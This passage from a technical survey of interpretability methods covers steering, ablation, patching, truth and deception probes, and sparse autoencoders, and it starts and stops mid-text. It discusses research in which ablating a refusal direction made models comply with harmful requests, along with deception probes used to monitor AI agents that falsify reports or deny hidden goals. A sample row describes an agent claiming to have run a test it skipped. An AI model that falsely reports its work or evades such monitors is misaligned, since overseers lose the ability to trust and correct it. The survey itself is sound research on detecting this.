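| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Most models did just as well without their thoughts on the graph task, where researchers had reported the search. Aswal and colleagues also tried patching, copying thoughts from a normal run into a run on a different problem. This restored almost none of the original output on the graph task, but a good deal on arithmetic. The mixed version of Coconut did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so a model can depend on information in a way that harms its performance. Harding's test would miss this because it counts only edits that make the output worse.

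Aswal and colleagues also found directions in the graph-task thoughts that could change the answer when amplified, and concluded that influence is a matter of degree. But some of these edits made a component up to 100 times its normal size. Edits that large show that later layers can respond to the component, but they provide little evidence about what it does in an ordinary run.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, used the information that probes found in their activations at eight stages of training. From step 1,000 onwards, the probes predicted the correct answer to simple prompts with an AUC of at least 0.99. Xun then steered each model along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, the effect was within two standard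 deviations of the random average. In four of the five exceptions, all in the first 2,000 steps, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, so these reversed effects are weaker evidence than the general lack of any effect.

The largest model's own answer scores had an AUC of 0.52 early in training and 0.91 at the end, so it must have learned to use some information about the answer. The experiment shows that the direction the probe found was a poor way to influence that process, not that these models never used the information. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models found similar but weaker effects.

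### The refusal direction

In the best-known positive case, one direction both predicts and controls a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues studied refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They repeated this at different layers and token positions, then used separate validation prompts to choose the best direction.

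"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports two tests of whether chat models use a direction in their activations to refuse requests. Removing the direction at every layer and token position made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removal could have stopped the refusals simply by damaging the models, but this is unlikely because their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed mostly normal. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, consistently fell, so removal did have side effects.

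In *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, Leung (2026) repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating the direction reduced refusals of new harmful requests, but ablating a random direction did not.

Later work confirmed the effect but weakened the claim that refusal has a *single* direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model tested has regions of up to five dimensions in which all directions control refusal. Finding one direction that controls refusal therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

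Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often decline by mistake. Some were unsafe, while others were too vague to answer or asked for something the model could not do. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more details.

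Ablation separated the sets better than steering did. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the sets unrelated to safety. Steering alone would have suggested that all refusals share one mechanism.

A model can also stop refusing a request while still registering that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but did not remove the information that the request was harmful. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that these models use information along the refusal direction when they decline unsafe requests.

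### Steering a model while it reasons

A representation can also change during a single answer. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third when unrelated words replaced the names of the actions, such as "attack" for "pick up". As it reasoned about the renamed puzzles, its activations for the same action under different names became more alike.

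To test whether this helped, the researchers took vectors for each action from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in attempts at 100 other puzzles. They mixed each vector *v* with the original activation,

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

and then rescaled the result to the length of *h*. From layer 20 onwards, this improved accuracy more than random vectors did. Vectors averaged over many different names for an action helped most, which suggests that they carried something about the action rather than the word. In the best cases accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points, but the average gain was smaller.

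Random vectors also improved accuracy in the first ten layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meanings of the words. Comparing the refined vectors only with the unedited model would therefore have overstated their effect. The researchers also tried subtracting the refined vectors. At the best layers, this reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting the vectors of the wrong actions. QwQ-32B therefore seems to use these representations, but they explain only part of its success.

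### Activations outside their normal range

Later layers may respond strangely to an activation that no real input produces. Even deleting a direction can cause this. Suppose that "blue" stories average 5 along *r* and "green" stories average 3. Ablation sets both to 0, which is further from "blue" than any normal "green" story, so the model might answer "green" every time. Setting both to 4 would remove the difference and stay within the normal range:

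*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r* + 4*r*

Testers should compare the edited activations with unedited ones, both in length and along the direction in question. Rescaling an edited activation, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, gives it a normal length, but it may still be abnormal in other ways.

The steering strength α also means little on its own. Joad and colleagues used α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B and α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. A report should give the size of the edit relative to a typical activation and show results for several strengths. An effect that appears only at strengths just below those that make the text incoherent is poor evidence that the model normally uses the information.

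### Other parts of the network can compensate

If an ablation has no effect, another component may have taken over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. The change in the final output then understates the ablated layer's normal contribution. Aswal and colleagues raise the same possibility for their graph task, where the models may have reached the answer another way once the thoughts were removed.

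The tester can look for compensation by ablating the suspected backup at the same time, or by patching in contradictory information instead of removing the original. Harding suggests measuring the ablation's effect at each layer by applying the model's unembedding step to that layer's output and seeing which token scores highest. If the ablation changes the prediction at layer 19 but the original answer returns by layer 30, the layers in between have probably compensated.

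### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching along one direction can create an effect through a pathway the model was not using, even though this seems more precise than patching a whole activation. For example, a toy activation might have two entries. The first is 1 if Maxi believes "blue" and −1 if he believes "green", but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in every story, but if it were positive, later layers would make the model answer "blue".

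A "green" story has the activation (−1, 0) and a "blue" story has (1, 0). Patching the whole activation from the second story into the first gives (1, 0), and the answer rightly stays "green". Now suppose that the tester patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two stories differ by √2 along it, so the patch adds

√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

and the activation becomes (0, 1). The second entry is now positive and the model answers "blue", although that entry never differed between the stories. The diagonal direction predicts the belief and changes the answer, but the model does not use the belief.

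One remedy is to patch the whole activation as well. If only the narrower patch works, the result is suspect. Another remedy is to use the weights to work out which part of the direction can affect later layers, and patch only that part. In the toy example that part is (0, 1). Both stories have the value 0 along it, so the patch does nothing.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Patching results also depend on how the tester makes the second run differ from the first. The tester can add random noise to the embeddings or replace a few words so that the text remains normal, as in the story where Maxi watches the move. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that these two methods can identify different components as important. They generally favour replacing words, because noise can push activations out of their normal range. The type of ablation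 matters too, as it did for the GPT-2 circuit.

The metric can also hide an effect. If the probability of "blue" is already 0.1%, a component that makes "blue" even less likely can barely change that probability, but it may shift the log-odds a lot. Aswal and colleagues compared the full probability distributions over the next token, leaving out fixed phrases such as "The answer is", which would be easy to predict in either run. Testers should choose the corruption and metric before seeing the results, then report whether a different choice leads to the same conclusion.

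### Directions that predict well but steer badly

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured both prediction and steering. They looked for directions that encode which category something belongs to, such as the country a city is in. To steer the completion of "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activations for "Paris" and added the direction for Germany. They counted the edit as successful if "Germany" became more likely than "France".

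| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Steered | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms, the directions could be used to decode the right category in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time, but to steer the model successfully only 12% of the time. Directions learned in one domain often still worked for decoding in another, but steering success dropped sharply.

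Such a gap can arise because a probe can use an entry of the activation that is unrelated to the property. Suppose one entry holds Maxi's belief plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along this direction changes both entries, although the belief affects only the first. The difference between the average activations for the two beliefs points along the first entry alone.

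That does not always work, however. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions based on simple averages steered successfully only 16% of the time, compared with 35% for a linear classifier and 56% for Sakata and colleagues' method, which they had tuned for both decoding and steering on separate data. If the aim is to change behaviour, it makes sense to choose the direction by its effect on behaviour and then test it on new inputs.

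### Controls and the claim they support

Most of these problems call for a comparison with another edit. A report on an intervention should include:

- many random directions, with edits of the same size at the same layers and tokens
- vectors of the same kind for the wrong concept, such as the shuffled action vectors
- ablation of as many random directions as the real test removed, if it removed more than one
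- questions whose answers should stay the same, and unrelated tasks that would reveal general damage
- results for several strengths, and for pushes in both directions
- prompts that played no part in finding the direction or choosing the layer

Two stories usually differ very little along a random direction, so patching along it produces a tiny edit, which the tester should scale up to the size of the real one. In Sakata and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, random edits of equal size succeeded 0.14% of the time, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the real edits' 56% success rate.

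They also checked whether each edit changed the related answers it should and preserved the rest. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia, but if the edit moves Tokyo to France, those answers should change too. For locations, their edits preserved the shared answers in 85% of cases, and edits that moved a place to another continent changed the model's answer about the continent in 63%. Directions based on averages preserved slightly more shared answers but changed the continent in only 35%. A report needs both figures because a weak edit can look very precise when it changes almost nothing.

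For Maxi, a good result might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In 200 new pairs of two-cupboard stories, we patched layer 18 along the belief direction at the end of the sentence about the move. This switched the answer about Maxi's belief in 81% of pairs and the answer about the chocolate's current location in 2%. Patching along random directions of the same size switched the belief answer in 3%, and patching the whole activation switched it in 88%.

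This supports the claim that the model uses information along this direction when it answers questions about Maxi's belief in such stories. The model may also reach the answer in other ways. The direction may represent something that always accompanies the belief in these stories, such as the last place Maxi saw the chocolate, rather than the belief itself.

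## Testing whether the representation means what its label says

In the two-cupboard stories, Maxi always believes the chocolate is where he last saw it, so more of these stories cannot show whether the direction in layer 18 represents his belief or the last place he saw the chocolate. A story with a misleading phone call can separate the two. Suppose Maxi sees the chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. Nobody moves it, but his sister phones and wrongly tells him it is now in the green one. The direction should then indicate blue if it represents where he last saw the chocolate, and green if it represents where he believes it is.

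### Why strong evidence can carry the wrong label

Interventions can't distinguish between two labels that agree on every input in the experiment. For example, the supposed cyberattack direction might track technical reasoning in general. Similarly, removing a direction for falsehood in general would make a model honest, so the direction would look as if it represented deception. Removing it might also stop the model from writing sarcasm or fiction, but researchers would only find this out by testing for it.

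*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact case of two labels that coincide. Researchers often train truth probes on examples in which the model complies with an instruction to answer correctly. In these examples the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same probe. When the instructions call for a false answer, the two labels become opposites, and for any probe

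AUC for "true" + AUC for "prescribed" = 1

On trials where the prescribed answer conflicts with the truth, a probe with an AUC of 0.08 as a truth detector has an AUC of 0.92 as a detector of the prescribed answer. In one comparison, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out compliant examples, but on the same conflicting trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An AUC far below 0.5 doesn't show that a model has lost track of the truth, because the probe may be reliably detecting something else.

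### Pulling rival labels apart

The procedure resembles the design of the Maxi stories. The tester lists other things that the direction might track, then builds inputs on which the candidates disagree. For a supposed deception direction, the list might begin like this:

| Input | Model means to mislead | Model's text is false | Model plays a role | Text is about deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
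| It tells a user that it ran a test it skipped | yes | yes | no | no |
| It picks true facts that leave a false impression | yes | no | no | no |
| It makes a sarcastic remark | no | yes | no | no |
| It recites a lying character's line for a rehearsal | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It gives correct directions in the voice of a pirate | no | no | yes | no |
| It accurately summarises a fraud trial | no | no | no | yes |

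Gupta and colleagues add high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters and negative sentiment to the list of things the probe might be detecting instead. The tester should fix the probe's threshold in advance, then report the hit rate for each row where the label predicts "yes" and the false-positive rate for each row where it predicts "no".

A probe with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms for each lie it catches when lies are rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, a monitor that catches 57% of lies and flags 2% of honest responses will raise about 35 false alarms for every lie it catches. The false positive rate could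 be much higher on fiction or sarcasm than on neutral text.

The activations in that experiment came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of runs by a different model, Google's Gemini. The probe detected how GLM responds to a text in which an agent falsifies something, so it also cannot be labelled a detector of intentions inside Gemini.

### Stress tests of deception probes

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on two published probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both in 2025, one ("Instructed-Pairs") on instructions to complete facts honestly or deceptively and the other ("Roleplaying") on characters with an incentive to lie. In every stress test, the model openly did what the prompt asked, so any alarm counted as a false positive.

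| Task | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting an actor's line | 87% to 100% for both probes |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 96% for Roleplaying, 4% for Instructed-Pairs |
| Answering as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | under 36% for both probes |

In one test, the model plays a student and recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception, and cannot distinguish a lie from a harmless recital.

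The tests with low rates are harder to interpret. The alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the rate may be low because there was no falsehood to detect. In the paraphrasing example, the model surrounds the lie with honest remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version". The score is an average over all the tokens in the response, so these remarks may have lowered it. The recital and sarcasm results still contradict the label "intent to deceive", but the correct label remains uncertain. The results also cover only two probes on one model.

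*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion. The choice of system prompt (the model's standing instructions) explained 70.6% of the variance in how well its deception probes performed, while the training data explained only 2.5%. The paper infers that such probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. But the prompts contrast instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, so a probe that detected the instruction itself would show the same pattern.

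Good transfer to new topics also doesn't prove that a probe's label is right. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three shared a prompt template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Changing the topic can't rule that out, because it tests only explanations that vary with the topic.

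### The same alarm can be a hit or a false positive

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, also tested probes on characters with false beliefs, but they wanted the probes to flag them. They collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three models, half of them from 15 characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Under their definition, a model lies if it contradicts what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They defend this on safety grounds, because a user who reads that the earth is flat is misinformed whatever the model's reason for writing it.

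Gupta and colleagues would count an alarm on the medieval physician as a false positive, while von Klinski and colleagues would count the lack of one as a miss. Both can be right, since they are testing different labels. Researchers have to choose between the labels, based on what the probe is for, before they can calculate an error rate.

Even by this broader definition, many of the eight earlier probes that they tested failed. In the ordinary version of the test, the system prompt gives the answer away, because only false answers follow a prompt to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, and this version caused the most trouble. To find out why, they built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one rival:

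- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model considers a false answer more likely than the true one.
- **The character's belief:** the prompt says that the character privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

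Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three and had the best overall performance on the character data. Its training data consisted of elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, so its success on the compliance test is less surprising than its success on the other two. But this also suggests that earlier failures could be remedied by training probes on data in which truth is not correlated with the properties that usually accompany it.

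### A favourable result for a narrower label

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose a label that is easier to verify than deception. They tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and explicitly left out misleading truths and the intent to deceive. They accepted three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says it when it has no reason to lie, or the model had to learn it in training.

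Their training set has 163,016 transcripts, balanced between honest and dishonest. Many of them end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?":

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| honest | Yes | honest |
| honest | No | a lie |
| deceptive | Yes | a lie |
| deceptive | No | honest |

Neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" is enough to identify a lie. However, the strongest probe is a small transformer that takes input from many tokens and layers, so it might infer the contradiction from the conversation instead of detecting what the model believes.

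The most impressive test addresses this worry. It compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. The transcripts were structurally identical, with the models' reasoning removed, so a monitor with access only to the text could not have told them apart. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Other evaluations compared a model's real hidden goal with goals it did not have and reached AUCs of up to 0.997, so a general difference between two models does not fully explain the results.

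Familiarity could also explain these results. A model trained to pursue a goal may react to any mention of it, whether or not it is lying. A tester could check this by comparing the probe's scores when the model denies the goal and when it honestly admits to it. If the probe gives a low score for the admission, "knowing falsehood" becomes a much more convincing label. Hollinsworth and colleagues often score the difference between "Yes" and "No" replies to the same question, which is a step towards this comparison. The training data are also mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning.

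### When a truth direction counts as a belief

A model can knowingly state a falsehood only if it has a belief about the matter, so the label "knowing falsehood" is only as reliable as the test for belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

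| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Compare them with settled, everyday facts |
| Coherence | They obey logic and probability, and don't depend on wording | Decode a sentence, its negation, paraphrases and combinations with other sentences |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Train a probe on cities and test it, unchanged, on arithmetic or plants |
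| Use | The model relies on them as one would rely on a belief | Push a true belief towards "false" and check whether related answers get worse |

A probe can classify true and false sentences accurately by detecting something that merely correlates with truth. Test sentences have to be uncontroversial, so "true" will usually coincide with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners". Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that detected only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would fail in this way.

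Coherence catches that mistake without needing to know which sentences are true. If *p* is the decoded degree of belief, it should satisfy

*p*(A) + *p*(not A) = 1 and *p*(A and B) ≤ *p*(A)

A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.7 to "Paris is not in France" fails the first equation. But coherence alone is too weak to identify a belief, because what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some fictional world, can be just as coherent as what is true. Burns and colleagues had trained probes to be coherent, and these too proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations.

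Uniformity matters because people want to use a truth probe on questions whose answers they don't know. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the best direction for truth could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and accept that better decoding methods might still reveal it.

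The test for use needs a task in which a false belief should make the model's answers worse in a predictable way. For example, suppose someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the tester edits the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. Tasks that involve lying are less suitable, because knowing the truth also helps a model deceive.

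The conditions also help identify whose belief a probe has found. A model playing a flat-earther might have a representation of the character's views that is coherent and guides its answers, but that representation would fail the accuracy condition. Harding's information and use criteria correspond roughly to accuracy and use here. Coherence and uniformity are specific to truth, since there is no reason to expect a representation of nouns, for example, to obey the laws of probability.

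### Features that come without a label

Probes start from a label and look for a direction. Sparse autoencoders reverse the order: they find directions first, and researchers label them afterwards. The method rests on the idea that a network stores more properties than its activations have entries, but that only a few of them are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a short weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

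*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, *z* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant offset. An encoder calculates the *z* values from *h*, and a decoder holds the directions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

where *ĥ* is the reconstructed activation. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Some newer versions instead allow only a fixed number of active features. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model whose activations have 2,304 entries, a typical dictionary has 73,728 features.

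Nobody can label so many features by hand, so researchers use language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which GPT-4o mini receives up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second copy receives only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, so random guessing would give 0.5.

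This measures how well a description predicts the feature, but the test is fairly easy because the 50 other texts are chosen at random. If a feature responds to all false statements and its label is "deception", few random texts will contain the sarcasm or fiction needed to expose the mistake. A stricter version would replace some of the random texts with ones for which rival labels make different predictions.

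### Partly random features score almost as well

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three versions in which training could not change certain parts freely. One had fixed random directions in the decoder. In another, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The third had fixed random weights in the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. The headline comparison, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, uses the best of the three on each measure:

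| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing: predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't establish that a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features. This warning is right, but saying that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders overstates how well the baselines did. In significance tests across models, layers and versions, the fully trained autoencoders did better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

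The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target:

*d* = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (target)

Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a similarity of 0.6 leaves room for a lot of learning. Both versions with restricted decoders also have fully trained encoders. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and an automatic label describes exactly that, so these versions would be expected to get good labels. The version with a random encoder is the fairer comparison for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even that share is a concern, because training did not choose the encoder directions for those features.

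A synthetic experiment shows more directly that an autoencoder can score well while learning the wrong features. The researchers built activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and set each autoencoder to the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (in one case, 3 of 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. On real activations, TopK lost its advantage over the partly random versions. If autoencoders trained on language models also favour common features, a search through a dictionary could easily miss a rare property,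 and many properties that matter for safety are rare.

Another null model randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reflect only the input, as with probes on random networks.

### An audit of the benchmarks

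Researchers usually use SAEBench, a suite that includes the last three measures in the table, to compare sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of its tests. It repeated each one with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and used synthetic data with 16,384 known features to check whether better autoencoders scored higher.

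Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. The first measures whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier, and the second measures whether deleting them damages one probe more than related ones. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. At its standard setting, the first test ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. The second test's scores had almost no correlation with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either test.

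Sparse probing performed best, especially a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. In the synthetic experiment, sparse-probing scores had rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 with the quality of the directions, for features the autoencoders could be expected to contain. Even so, the newer version did not reliably distinguish variants of a single design.

The audit also helps interpret the small gaps in the comparison with random baselines. For an autoencoder on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on one-feature sparse probing, before the difference is reliable. By that standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) is probably real, but a 0.03 gap in sparse probing (0.72 against 0.69) would not be reliable if it came from a single pair of runs. The synthetic data contain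 no language, so the audit could not test whether a higher interpretability score means a more accurate label.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Some measures do separate trained features from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image models and thousands of pictures that people had already annotated with attributes such as the pattern on a bird's breast. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together are active on the pictures annotated with it. An attribute may need several features because an autoencoder can split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and one for bellies.

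A match of this kind is still a correlation, so they also edited pictures to change exactly one attribute, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off:

score = (average change in features for the added attribute) − (average change in features for the removed attribute)

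A perfect response scores 1 − (−1) = 2. For untrained autoencoders and random activations, the score dropped almost to zero, and the matching score also fell clearly. Three existing measures did not consistently make this distinction, and one of them gave the untrained autoencoder the better score.

The two new measures sometimes disagree. On the bird pictures, TopK dictionaries matched the annotations better as they grew to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches must have depended on things that merely accompany the attribute, so matching alone would have made the labels look better as they became less trustworthy.

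Klotz and colleagues tested only image models, and their method can't assess a concept that nobody has annotated. But the main idea also applies to text, where it is often easier to change one fact and keep the rest. For example, the sister's phone call changes Maxi's belief but leaves the other facts the same.

### How narrow the label should be

A semantic label is justified if the tester has identified plausible alternatives, tried inputs on which the label and the alternatives disagree, and found that the representation matches the label each time. To support a claim that the model uses the representation, interventions have to meet the same standard. For example, ablating a deception direction should reduce lies without affecting sarcasm, fiction or translation.

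If the tests don't rule out a rival interpretation, the label should be broadened to include it. The direction that activates on recited lines and sarcasm is at best a direction for false or role-played statements, and calling it "deception" wrongly implies that it separates deception from acting and sarcasm. Where tests are missing, the claim should be narrower. A probe tested only on short English answers supports a claim only about short English answers. A representation with a broad label can still be useful. A detector that ignores motives may suit someone who wants to keep all false statements out of an encyclopaedia, but it would be a poor monitor for a model that helps people write novels.

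In the Maxi example, if the direction points to the green cupboard in 91% of the stories with the phone call, "last place seen" can't be the whole explanation. But the direction could still represent the last place mentioned, or where the sister says the chocolate is. The tester would need stories that mention the blue cupboard after the call, and others in which the sister says the same thing to a neighbour while Maxi is out of earshot. If the direction still follows what Maxi has been led to think, "where Maxi believes the chocolate is" becomes a fair label. The broader label "beliefs of other people" would require tests with different characters and beliefs about things other than location.

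## Working out and testing the mechanism

Even if a direction in layer 18 represents where Maxi believes the chocolate is, and the model uses it to answer, we don't know how the model works out what he believes. One attention head might copy the last place he saw the chocolate, and another might overwrite it when his sister phones. Or the model might store every event and search through them when someone asks about Maxi. A mechanism is an account of what each part does and how the parts depend on each other. It lets us make predictions that we couldn't make from a causal effect alone. For example, if a separate head handles phone calls, disabling it should make the model ignore the calls but answer questions about stories without calls as before.

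### From an effect to a role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use examples from neuroscience to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but several accounts of its role may predict the same change. For example, suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover their song. The sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect is weak evidence of what the silenced region does.

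Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation first, then derive what should change and what should not. Suppose ablating an attention head makes the model's answers about Maxi worse. The head might carry where he thinks the chocolate is, or only whether he watched it being moved. To find out which, a tester could use two stories. In story A, Maxi is away while someone moves the chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one. In story B, he watches someone move it from a basket to a drawer. The tester copies the head's output from story B into the model as it reads story A. The model should then answer "drawer" if the head carries the location, or "green" if it carries only the fact that he watched.

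We can know each part's role without knowing how the parts are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement, and activity on both sides of a motor region during the wait predicted the movement. Each side might have sustained this activity alone, or the two might have depended on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side at a time would not have shown this, and ablating attention heads one by one would likewise not reveal this kind of organisation.

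### Testing a simple algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to test a complete account of this kind. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a location in the network, and makes corresponding changes to the variables and their matching locations. If the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

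Their example is a network that adds three numbers, *a* + *b* + *c*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *s* = *a* + *b*, stores the result at location L, and then adds *c*. The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction from the algorithm:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at L. According to the hypothesis, this activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
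3. Run the base input again with the source's activation at L.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 agrees with the hypothesis, but it also agrees with others. Each number in this source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them adds 6. A source such as (4, 9, 5) separates the possibilities:

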